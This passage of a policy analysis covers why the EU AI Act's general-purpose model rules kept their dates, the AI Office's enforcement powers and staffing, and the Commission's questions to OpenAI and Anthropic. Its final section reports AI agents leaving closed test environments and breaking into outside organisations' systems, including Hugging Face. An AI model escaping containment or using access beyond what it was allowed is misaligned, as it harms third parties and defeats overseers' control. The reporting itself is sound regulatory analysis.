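The groups had access to influential people. Benifei signed the July letter, and Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs on the omnibus, signed the red lines call as an individual. So did Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl, former vice-chairs for the code of practice. Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society, is vice-chair of the Scientific Panel. Digital-rights groups have similar access. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology as one of its two co-chairs.

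The groups' access does not prove that they influenced policy. Benifei had defended the model rules long before the letter, and people may sign a statement because they already agree with it. Members of the Scientific Panel serve as independent experts, so Moës does not represent his organisation there.

The Commission has used similar arguments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that at a conference in autumn 2026, Virkkunen answered American objections by saying that pro-innovation regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. The Commission had promoted "trustworthy AI" as a European advantage since 2019, before most of these groups were prominent in Brussels, so they may have learned the argument from the Commission.

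It is no clearer whether the groups influenced the timing of enforcement. The July signatories asked the Commission to act early, and within months it was questioning developers, but the summer's incidents would have given it reason to do so without any letter. The Commission's omnibus proposal had left the systemic-risk duties alone, so the groups had little to stop, and their lobbying is at most one of several explanations for why those duties survived. The best evidence of their influence is from 2021, when FLI's August warning came three months before the Council first suggested separate treatment for general-purpose AI, although the sequence alone doesn't show that one led to the other.

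## Why the model rules kept their dates and the high-risk rules did not

Lobbying by safety groups is one of seven explanations for why the model rules survived. The others are that technical standards for high-risk systems were late, that the systemic-risk duties cost European firms little, that few developers wanted those duties cut, that the Commission wanted to keep its powers, that Europe did not want to appear to yield to Washington, and that new frontier models caused alarm in spring 2026.

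In July 2025 the Commission refused to pause the model rules, and in November it proposed to delay only the high-risk rules. Parliament and the Council kept this distinction, and the law firm Steptoe confirms that the final law does not "suspend or defer" the duties on GPAI models. Because the Commission made these two main decisions in 2025, events in 2026 can at most explain why lawmakers did not change them.

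| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The standards bodies announce that work on the high-risk standards will continue into 2026 |
| 3–4 July 2025 | Chief executives ask for a two-year pause of both sets of rules, and the Commission refuses |
| 10 July 2025 | The Code of Practice appears |
| 2 August 2025 | The model rules start to apply |
| 16 September 2025 | Mario Draghi calls for a pause of the high-risk rules only |
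| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to delay the high-risk rules only |
| March 2026 | The Council and Parliament adopt their negotiating positions |
| Early May 2026 | Seven chief executives call for simpler digital rules, and negotiators reach a deal |

### The missing standards

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Digital Omnibus, gives the official reason for the delay. Standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected.

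The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems, such as robustness and human oversight, in general terms. A harmonised standard translates them into technical steps, and authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the corresponding requirement. Without a standard, the maker of a hiring tool has to work out its own tests and can't be sure that the authorities will accept them.

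In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, which bring together the standards bodies of 34 European countries, to write the standards. They were supposed to finish by August 2025, a year before the first high-risk rules were due to apply. In April 2025 they told Euronews that the work would "extend into 2026", since the drafts still had to go through editing, consultations, votes and an assessment by the Commission. According to slides published by the Council of the EU, the first standards would arrive in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, after the rules were due to apply. The slides attributed the delay to the novelty of the subject, the need for consensus and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard before.

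In October 2025 the two bodies took emergency measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a plan for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the national members approved a draft in the public consultation, it would skip the usual final vote, and any remaining comments would wait for the next edition. Several key people involved opposed the plan, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025).

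The European Commission's November proposal fits well with the explanation that rules kept their dates if their supporting documents were ready and lost them if not. The model rules had a code and guidelines, and the Commission described them in the proposal as "already applicable". The high-risk rules had no standards. The duty to mark AI-generated content, whose code was unfinished, got a short grace period for existing systems only.

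The length of the delay also roughly fits the timetable for the standards. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026. The Commission had proposed that, once it confirmed that support was available, the rules would start six months later for sensitive uses and 12 months later for regulated products. If the standards had arrived at the end of 2026 and the Commission had confirmed this at once, the rules would have started in mid-2027 and at the end of 2027. The dates in the final law are about five and seven months later, which leaves some time for the Commission to assess the standards or for further delays to them.

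This explanation fits July 2025 less well, because the Code of Practice was late too. In the letter that Pinsent Masons quotes, the chief executives gave its absence as a reason for a pause. The Commission still kept the date, so a late document was not enough to bring about a delay.

One difference was that the AI Office had chosen the code's drafters and could press them to finish, whereas CEN and CENELEC are independent and work by consensus. The Act allowed the Commission to write common specifications itself. In April 2025 its spokesman told Euronews that it might consider "temporary alternative solutions" if the standards were late, but it proposed a delay instead.

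Some of the companies that cited the standards also saw a delay as an opportunity to change the rules later. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), a paper by the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, argued that a pause would remove "artificial time pressure" from the debate and allow Parliament and the Council to assess whether the Act worked in practice and where it needed to be improved.

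### Draghi's distinction

Draghi's 2024 report had given the simplification programme much of its authority, so his view of the AI Act mattered. In a speech a year later, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025) called the Act a source of uncertainty but said its first rules had "landed without major complications". He said that codes signed by most major developers, together with the Commission's guidelines, had "clarified responsibilities". He wanted to pause only the next stage, on high-risk systems in areas such as infrastructure and health, "until we better understand the drawbacks".

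The Commission made the same distinction two months later, but the idea did not come from Draghi. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, 'radical simplification' of GDPR*, reported that the speech added weight to existing talks on a delay. By the end of that month, one proposal under discussion was to postpone the high-risk rules by up to a year, according to the SGH Warsaw School of Economics (2025). Its supporters cited the missing standards, which Draghi did not mention. His doubts were about the effects of the high-risk rules, and complete standards would not necessarily have removed those doubts.

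His speech probably made it harder for other advocates of simplification to demand a pause of the model rules, since he had cited the code for those rules as a success. But he also said that enforcement should rest on "ex post assessment", meaning assessment after the fact, and should judge models by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks, whereas Article 55 requires developers to assess risks before anyone has demonstrated them in the real world. If lawmakers adopted Draghi's principle, it could weaken the systemic-risk duties without changing their dates.

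### Who pays, and the case of Mistral

The high-risk rules affect many European companies, from manufacturers of medical devices to banks that score loan applicants. The systemic-risk duties affect a few developers, most of them American. Draghi said in his speech that the United States produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, China 15 and the EU three. If European politicians mainly wanted to protect European firms from costs, that would explain why they delayed the high-risk rules but kept the dates for the systemic-risk duties.

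The final law's lighter regime for machinery supports this explanation. So does a May 2026 op-ed by the chief executives of ASML, Airbus, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens, which ran in newspapers including Handelsblatt and Corriere della Sera, according to The Star's *Top European tech CEOs call for easier AI rules* (2026). The executives warned that Europe was "still debating regulation" more than three years after ChatGPT, while others had moved on to using AI in robots and other physical systems.

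The full op-ed, *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call* (Ericsson), has little to do with frontier models. The seven companies, with combined revenues of €417 billion, complained of "unnecessarily complex and often overlapping rules" and asked for "agile guardrails" instead of detailed requirements. Their practical examples concerned data-sharing contracts, intellectual property and industrial uses of AI. They also wanted looser merger rules and more private capital. They did not mention the AI Act or GPAI models, or ask for a delay.

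The Stack reported that the executives had met Ursula von der Leyen the week before, and the op-ed came out just as negotiators were returning to the omnibus after talks had stalled. Heise noted that observers had expected a stalemate only a week earlier. The executives may have helped to speed up the deal, but they cannot have caused the delay to the high-risk rules, because the Commission had proposed that delay six months before and the Council and Parliament had both accepted it in March.

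The July 2025 letter fits this explanation less well. Most of its signatories would never have had systemic-risk duties, yet they wanted the model rules paused too. Firms that build on other companies' models may have expected developers to respond to the rules by raising prices or releasing models later in Europe. Or they may simply have wanted the broadest possible pause.

Mistral is the hardest case for the view that costs to European firms decided the outcome, because it is European and would bear the costs of training its own large models under the rules. On that view, it should have won some relief, or at least kept its government's support. France had opposed binding model rules in November 2023, partly on Mistral's behalf, but is not known to have asked for changes to the systemic-risk duties in 2026. The Commission refused the delay that Mistral and the other signatories had requested,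 and Mistral signed the code. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed the op-ed alongside ASML, which had invested in his company, but the op-ed does not mention the duties.

The model rules thus survived although Mistral, a prominent European company, had asked to postpone them. A weaker version of the explanation remains plausible, in which the number of European firms the rules burden matters more than whether they burden any. A single developer could not build the kind of coalition that backed the manufacturers. Mistral's own interest in a delay had probably also weakened, because once it had signed the code and begun to comply, a delay would have helped it less and would have benefited its larger American rivals too.

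### How much demand there was for a cut

By November 2025, many developers had little reason to campaign against the model rules, because most of the largest had signed the code and several already had the kinds of policies it covered. The governments' silence in 2026 fits this explanation, since governments usually hear about a rule from the companies that dislike it.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, says that companies and other stakeholders often wanted clarity on how to apply digital rules more than changes to the rules. The model rules had more of that clarity than the high-risk rules. However, the claim about stakeholders is the Commission's own reading of consultations on digital law as a whole, and the Commission had an interest in presenting its amendments as sufficient.

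Airbus, ASML and Mistral signed both the July 2025 letter and the op-ed ten months later. In the letter they explicitly demanded a pause of the model rules, but in the op-ed they did not mention a pause. Demand for one seems to have faded in between, although an op-ed about industrial policy had less room for details.

But the Commission refused the pause on 4 July, before the code was finished and anyone could sign it. Some companies may have signed because they had already lost the argument over the dates, so their signatures could be as much a result of the rules keeping their dates as a cause of it.

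The CCIA still objected to the compute threshold in November. But this was a narrower demand than a two-year pause, and the Commission could meet it without reopening the law.

### Powers the Commission holds itself

National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while only the Commission enforces the model rules. Delaying the high-risk rules therefore mainly postponed the national authorities' powers. The Commission left the model rules alone and proposed extending its own supervision by widening the AI Office's remit, as it would have done if it wanted to protect its own position.

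The best evidence for this explanation is that the Commission did not ask to delay its own power to fine model providers. That power was due to start on 2 August 2026, the same day as the first high-risk rules. The same amendment could have postponed both, even though the duties of model providers already applied. The Commission cited unprepared national authorities as a reason to delay the high-risk rules. It could have made a similar argument about the fines, since it acknowledged that its own AI staff were fully occupied, but it never suggested that the AI Office needed another year.

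However, the Commission also offered to give up its power to make a code of practice valid for every model provider. It had never used this power, but an institution concerned only with its own authority would probably not have offered to give it up. Another possible explanation for the November proposal is that officials who had spent a year preparing to enforce the rules saw no reason to stop.

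The other institutions had their own reasons to agree. Several governments tried to limit the AI Office's control over AI systems but did not challenge its control over the models, and the European Parliament and Council kept the Commission's exclusive competence over GPAI models. National governments had little to gain by taking over supervision of the models, since few could have afforded the specialists needed to test one.

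### Washington and the alarm of 2026

American officials attacked the EU's digital rules well before the omnibus. Vice President JD Vance criticised "excessive" European regulation in February 2025, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025), and the American government later opposed the code of practice. The model rules mostly bind American companies, so European leaders who did not want to appear weak had a reason to keep them.

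The same leaders still delayed the high-risk rules. The Week's *Why the EU is rolling back AI restrictions* cites a Politico report that lists American pressure and warnings from European industry and governments among the influences on the May 2026 deal. A general reluctance to yield to American pressure should have protected the whole Act. It could have protected the model rules in particular because delaying them would have looked like a favour to OpenAI, Google and Meta, while politicians could present the high-risk delay as help for European manufacturers.

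That would have been awkward in the autumn of 2025. The EU had just accepted a trade deal that Draghi described in his September speech as "largely on American terms". This is a plausible reason for leaving the model rules alone, but there is no direct evidence for it. No official is known to have given it as a reason, though one who acted on it would probably not have said so.

Alarm about frontier models is a weak explanation for why the model rules kept their dates, because it came late. Concern grew in spring 2026 about the ability of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks. By then the Commission's proposal was several months old, and the Council and Parliament settled their positions in March without changing the systemic-risk duties. The alarm may have discouraged a late attempt to weaken the duties during the trilogue, but no such attempt is known.

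The final law also suggests that the alarm did not influence lawmakers much, because the reasons given for two of its measures do not concern dangerous capabilities. The European Parliament and Council cite recent technological developments to justify the ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. They justify the AI Office's wider powers by the need for coherence and the reach of the systems it will supervise.

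The safety groups' two letters on enforcement are from July and November 2026, too late to affect the proposal or the deal. The influence of people with similar concerns is easier to see in the code of practice. Yoshua Bengio, who later signed the July letter, helped to write it. Because he and the other experts finished the code before August 2025, the Commission could keep the start date without leaving companies to interpret Article 55 alone. They helped by drafting a text the regulator could use rather than by lobbying it.

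### Whether anyone had really attacked the rules

A more sceptical reading is that the model rules did not need defending. After July 2025 no government or party group is known to have publicly demanded that the systemic-risk duties be delayed or cut, so nobody had to vote against such a demand. The rules may have survived because they had not yet burdened anyone much. The Commission could not yet impose fines, and a developer that disliked the duties could wait to lobby against them until they became a burden.

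Low public attention also fits this reading. When negotiators reached their deal in May 2026, The Week listed the parts of the Act that would keep their original schedule. It mentioned the bans and the transparency duties but not the model rules. Few politicians could have expected to win or lose much by taking a position on them.

The Commission also called the omnibus a "first step" in its staff working document. The second step, the Digital Fitness Check, would examine the combined effect of the EU's digital rules and could lead to further changes in the second half of the Commission's term. Companies that expected another chance to change the model rules had less reason to fight over them in the omnibus.

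But the sceptical reading does not explain why, in July 2025, the Commission refused an explicit request to pause the model rules. The refusal did defend the rules, though it was fairly easy to make because there was hardly time left to pass a law postponing them.

If weak enforcement kept opponents quiet, opposition should have grown once the Commission could impose fines. The first evidence from Europe is mixed. The entrepreneurs and scientists who wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 wanted less regulation but apparently did not mention the systemic-risk duties. By then the Commission had sent developers questions but had not fined any, so European companies had not yet seen how strict enforcement would affect them.

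## What the AI Office can do since August 2026, and with what staff

Until 2 August 2026, a developer that ignored the model rules faced no penalty under the Act. Since then, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models, order models off the European market and impose fines. Article 88 of the Act reserves these powers for the Commission, which must entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to act only when they need help with their own cases.

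Until August 2027, the AI Office generally cannot enforce the rules against models that were on the EU market before August 2025. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advised providers to document which of their models this covers.

### Compliance dialogues

The AI Office begins with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. It has held them since 2025 to get developers to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's Q&A page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls them a "first tool of choice". The Office planned to continue and possibly intensify the talks after August 2026, and to use its formal powers only where talks are not enough.

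The Office can propose such talks at any time. A company cannot be fined for declining, but it can then expect a formal request. The Act separately allows for a "structured dialogue" before the Commission requests information, access to a model or corrective measures. The Office may skip this step, but inviting a provider to a structured dialogue restarts the period within which the Commission can impose a fine.

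Talks suit a small office that needs the developers' technical knowledge, but outsiders cannot see what the office asked for or obtained. Christoph (2026) warns in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that relying too much on informal contact would damage the Office's credibility. He points to the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect. The early cases produced no fines in the first year, but he believes platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission using its powers.

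### Requests for information

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand information from a provider without suspecting a breach. The Commission can ask for the documentation that the model rules already require, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. It can also ask on behalf of the Scientific Panel if the panel explains why its work requires the information.

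When the Commission requests information from a provider, it must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. Its lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write. The Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a request or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if the model meets every requirement.

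Some EU laws distinguish between a simple request and a request by formal decision. Under the Digital Services Act, for example, the Commission can fine a company for answering a simple request misleadingly, but not for leaving it unanswered. A company must answer a request made by formal decision, and can challenge the decision in court.

The AI Act does not make this distinction for information. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), mention a formal decision only for access to a model. A request for documents can therefore be an ordinary letter and still be binding. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told an MEP that such requests would become "mandatory" in August.

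Article 101 expressly allows fines for failing to comply with a request for information. The wording of Article 91 leaves a little room for argument, because it requires the letter to warn of fines for misleading information but does not mention failing to reply, so the letter looks like a simple request. It is less clear whether a company could challenge the letter in court straight away or would have to wait for a fine.

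Christoph thought the Office could either begin by sending requests to every signatory of the Code of Practice, which would make questions routine and reveal weak compliance early, or wait until something went wrong. By November 2026 the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about that year's incidents, which is closer to the second approach.

### Testing a model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. It may do so to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The second ground applies only to models with systemic risk and does not require a prior request for information. In both cases the Office must first consult the AI Board.

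The Commission then asks the provider for access and must explain its reasons and set a deadline. Its formal decision must specify the technical means and conditions. A provider that fails to give access risks a fine for that alone.

The procedural rules allow very deep access to a model if the purpose of the evaluation justifies it. The Commission can ask for the model's source code and weights, and access to the computers that run it. It can ask to inspect and change the model's internal state during a conversation, and its access may go beyond that of the company's own employees. For example, to find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, evaluators might need a version without safeguards that runs fast enough for thousands of test questions. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging so that the company cannot see those questions.

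The Commission can have outside experts run the tests. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, choose other experts through an open call or hire them through procurement. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with an AI provider, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the past 12 months. The provider can object that an expert is not independent or not competent, but the Commission decides.

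The independence check could be awkward in practice. Christoph noted that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and some of the qualified ones have probably gained their experience working for the developers. The rules do not automatically exclude these evaluators.

The law firm Orrick (2024) pointed out that the Commission cannot directly inspect a model provider's premises or interview its staff, though it can do both under the Digital Services Act. AP reported in July 2026 that the Commission could interview AI companies' staff. Articles 91 to 93, which set out the Commission's powers over models, do not mention interviews, so AP may have been referring to its separate powers over AI systems, which include inspections.

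### Orders to change or withdraw a model

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request three kinds of measures "where necessary and appropriate":

- The provider must do what it takes to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representative.
- The provider must reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation by the AI Office has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it.
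- The provider must restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The first item does not include the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. If a company released a frontier model without testing it properly, the Commission could fine the company for breaching Article 55, but it would itself have to evaluate the model before it could order new safeguards. The most important corrective power therefore depends on the Office's ability to test frontier models. The power to restrict or withdraw a model does not require an evaluation, although a court would probably expect strong evidence for so drastic a step.

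A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. This could be the quickest way to get a provider to add safeguards, since the Commission doesn't have to prove a breach and the provider doesn't have to admit one. The Commission can reopen the matter if the provider breaks its commitments, if it gave misleading information or if the risks change significantly.

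*Article 94* of the AI Act, as reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, gives model providers the rights that companies have under the EU's rules on product checks. The Commission must state exact reasons for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before imposing it. A company that then fails to carry out the measure can be fined for that.

The Commission's procedural rules let it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence points at first sight to a breach. A company might contest this power in court, because the articles the Commission based these rules on cover only evaluations and the conduct of proceedings on fines. During the omnibus negotiations, Estonia made a similar objection about the powers over AI systems.

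### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for breaching the model rules, mishandling a request for information, refusing access to a model and ignoring a corrective measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but this does not appear in the official text. A developer therefore cannot reduce the maximum fine it faces by withholding evidence of a more serious breach.

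The ceiling depends on the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year:

maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% × worldwide annual turnover

The maximum fine is €15 million for providers with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3 per cent of turnover for larger ones. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The fixed amount is a larger share of turnover for smaller developers. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory owe 30 per cent of it, because the Act's lower ceiling for small companies doesn't apply to these fines. However, the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

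The maximum fine of 7 per cent of turnover cited in some press reports comes from Article 99 and applies to prohibited practices, such as social scoring. A frontier developer could still face that fine if one of its products used a prohibited practice. The maximum is 6 per cent under the Digital Services Act and 4 per cent under the EU's data protection law.

To fine a company, the Commission must prove that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the company its preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to answer them in at most 50 pages plus annexes. The company can see the documents that the findings mention, with other firms' business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the rest of the evidence under strict confidentiality. When setting the fine, the Commission must take into account how serious the breach was,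 how long it lasted and any commitments the company has made. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. A request for information, a request for access or the opening of proceedings restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years in total. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these procedural rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers themselves took effect.

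It is doubtful whether the Commission can also charge a model provider for each day it fails to comply. Article 101 and the procedural rules mention such periodic penalties in passing, but neither sets a rate or specifies when they apply. Politics would also affect whether the Commission risks imposing a very large fine on an American company.

### How many people enforce the rules

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares for a July 2026 article in Tech Policy Press. The regulation and compliance team had 34 and the AI safety team had 38, together about half of the Office. These two teams don't spend all their time on the model rules, since the Office also enforces the bans and transparency rules for many products.

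Other published figures seem to conflict mostly because they count different things. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) gave 36 as the size of the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, not of the whole Office. This is close to the official's figure for the AI safety team. About a month earlier, Virkkunen told Parliament that the same unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. The differences could come from staff turnover or how each source counted temporary staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI said that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, which could describe either team.

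The Commission had only proposed adding 38 people to the Office when AP reported that the EU was already doing so. The posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget, which Parliament and the Council have to approve. In its omnibus proposal of November 2025, the Commission had also planned to recruit 38 people to supervise AI systems. If these are the same posts, they will add little to the staff who work on frontier models.

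The experts who wrote the code's safety chapter had asked for a safety unit of 100. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the November 2026 letter to EU leaders, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise GPAI models by 2030, according to Christoph. That would more than double the two teams. Pour Demain had found that the Office's projected staff and budget appeared inadequate for the work ahead. Christoph does not give its assumptions about the number of models or the hours each would take, so the figure is better evidence of a shortage than of its exact size. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* used the same number in 2025 for the staff of the whole Office, and said that even this might be too few.

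The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures from the Centre for Future Generations cited by Transformer. The British government also freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy. At least two people moved from the AI Office to the institute in 2025.

The comparison has limits, because these are early budgets and the two bodies do different work. The institute has no power to fine developers or demand access to their models, so it relies on their cooperation. But the AI Office needs the same scarce specialists, and it must also produce evidence that survives a challenge in court. With its present staff, it could send dozens of requests for information, but would find it much harder to evaluate several frontier models at once.

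### Outside experts

The AI Office can make up part of its staff shortage with outside help. It has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and the European Commission says one part of the contract covers the safety and security of AI agents. Contractors can build and run tests, but the Office still needs people who can judge the results and decide what the law requires.

The Scientific Panel is another source of expertise. The Commission had appointed its 60 members by early June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), and the panel first met shortly before enforcement began. Members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. Most are academics, and no country may have more than three members. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, chairs the panel. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who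 helped to write the code's safety chapter, are also members, so they can advise the Office on how to apply the code.

The panel advises on how to classify and evaluate models and can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The European Commission's *Article 90* allows an alert if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must describe the facts, give its reasons and name a contact at the provider. The Commission may then use any of its powers over model providers, after informing the AI Board.

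The Commission does not have to act on an alert, but inaction becomes harder to defend because it means setting aside the reasoned advice of the Commission's own experts. The European Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting in October 2026 on loss-of-control incidents, how far people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

The AI Office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI-enabled systems. He supports the Office's work on testing, evaluation and innovation. The Commission also lists him as a panel member on a page last updated in November 2026. If he holds both positions, he advises the Office from within while sitting on the panel that is supposed to advise it independently.

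### Complaints and whistleblowers

The Office also relies on people to report breaches. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes three confidential channels. One is a complaint tool that any person or organisation can use, but only to report providers of AI systems that the Office supervises. Another lets companies that build on GPAI models report the models' providers. If such a report leads to formal proceedings and the Commission plans to close them without a fine, the company that complained can comment first.

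The third channel is a whistleblower tool, open to people who work with providers of AI systems or models. It may be the most useful channel for the systemic-risk duties, because a developer's employees can know about a skipped test or concealed incident missing from its reports. But most employees of the largest developers work in the United States, where EU whistleblower law would probably do little to protect them.

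## The questions put to OpenAI and Anthropic after the 2026 incidents

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent requests for information to more than 30 developers. In November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic alone, about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. There is no public sign that it has opened formal proceedings against either company. If it does, the companies can argue that the AI Act doesn't cover the incidents because they happened during testing.

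### What the companies told the Commission in July

In mid-July, an autonomous AI agent based on two OpenAI models left a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*. Later accounts describe many agents, and ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* puts the number at more than 700. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered three outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, which were meant to keep the models away from real systems.

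The next day, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them privately before the incidents became public. The companies were going to send more information, and the Commission would then decide whether to follow up "more formally", according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face intrusion under the AI Act. If so, OpenAI at least considered that it might have a duty to report, though a company can report an incident as a precaution without accepting that the law applies.

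The MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by 高 (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

The Commission does not appear to have answered Benifei directly, but its officials' statement of 31 July contradicts him. Both could be partly right, since OpenAI may have told the Commission privately while MEPs and the public first read about the intrusion on the company's blog. Benifei's broader complaint gained some support in November, when Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, without saying which ones.

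### The requests of late August

Sources disagree about when the AI Office sent its first requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. He founded Prighter, which represents model providers in the EU, so he was well placed to know. A law-firm note on Mondaq gives 29 August, but this can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers "this week". *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a spokesman also confirmed that companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

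The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post in which Virkkunen announced the requests on the weekend of 29 and 30 August. The Commission confirmed them again on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

The requests came in two sets, one on safety and one on copyright and training data. Virkkunen said in October that the safety set had gone to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and the copyright set to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Together these roughly match the total of more than 30. The note on Mondaq gives more than 30 for the copyright set alone, but this seems to be the total for both sets. Mätzler describes the safety questions as additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, so some companies may have received both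 sets.

The safety set covered three subjects:

- *Security:* how the company protects its models, including whether it runs them in environments they cannot break out of.
- *Outside evaluation:* how the company uses independent experts to test its models.
- *Monitoring:* how the company follows the use of a model once it is on the market.

The first question was relevant to the July incidents, although the Commission sent the same questions to companies that had reported no incidents. It also sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work and how much time it needs. Article 55 does not specify either, so the AI Office was using the requests to tell companies what it expected as well as to find out what they did.

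Virkkunen later told journalists that the Act requires providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 does require providers to evaluate their models, but it does not say that outsiders must do it. The requirement for outside testing comes from the Code of Practice, which allows exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, so the difference matters little for them, but a company that refused to sign it, such as Meta, could dispute her claim.

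The Commission sent the copyright questions to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in the AI Office's informal talks, according to Mondaq. It asked them to provide the missing summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright law. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said the Commission had not questioned every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

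Chinese companies were among the recipients, which partly eases the worry that the Commission would supervise only developers that cooperate. All the companies replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, but the Commission has not published their answers or said how complete they were.

The AI Office titled the letters "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may leave such a request unanswered if it concerns an AI system, but must answer one that concerns a model. The title may therefore have led some recipients to think a reply was optional.

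### What Virkkunen said in October

The Commission at first refused to name any recipients. On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She also opened the Scientific Panel's special meeting that day.

In her remarks to the panel, she mentioned incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* lists European, Australian and American websites among the targets. By October the Commission therefore knew that the problem involved more than two companies and had reached Europe.

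Virkkunen feared fierce competition was pushing companies to release models they had not tested enough. She thought some developers' warnings about human extinction might be marketing, but said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The code, however, lets a company release a dangerous model if its safeguards reduce the risk to a level the company can justify.

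On 14 October, at a summit in Dublin, she said that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes her as promising "all necessary steps" to make companies comply. She did not name any companies in the speech.

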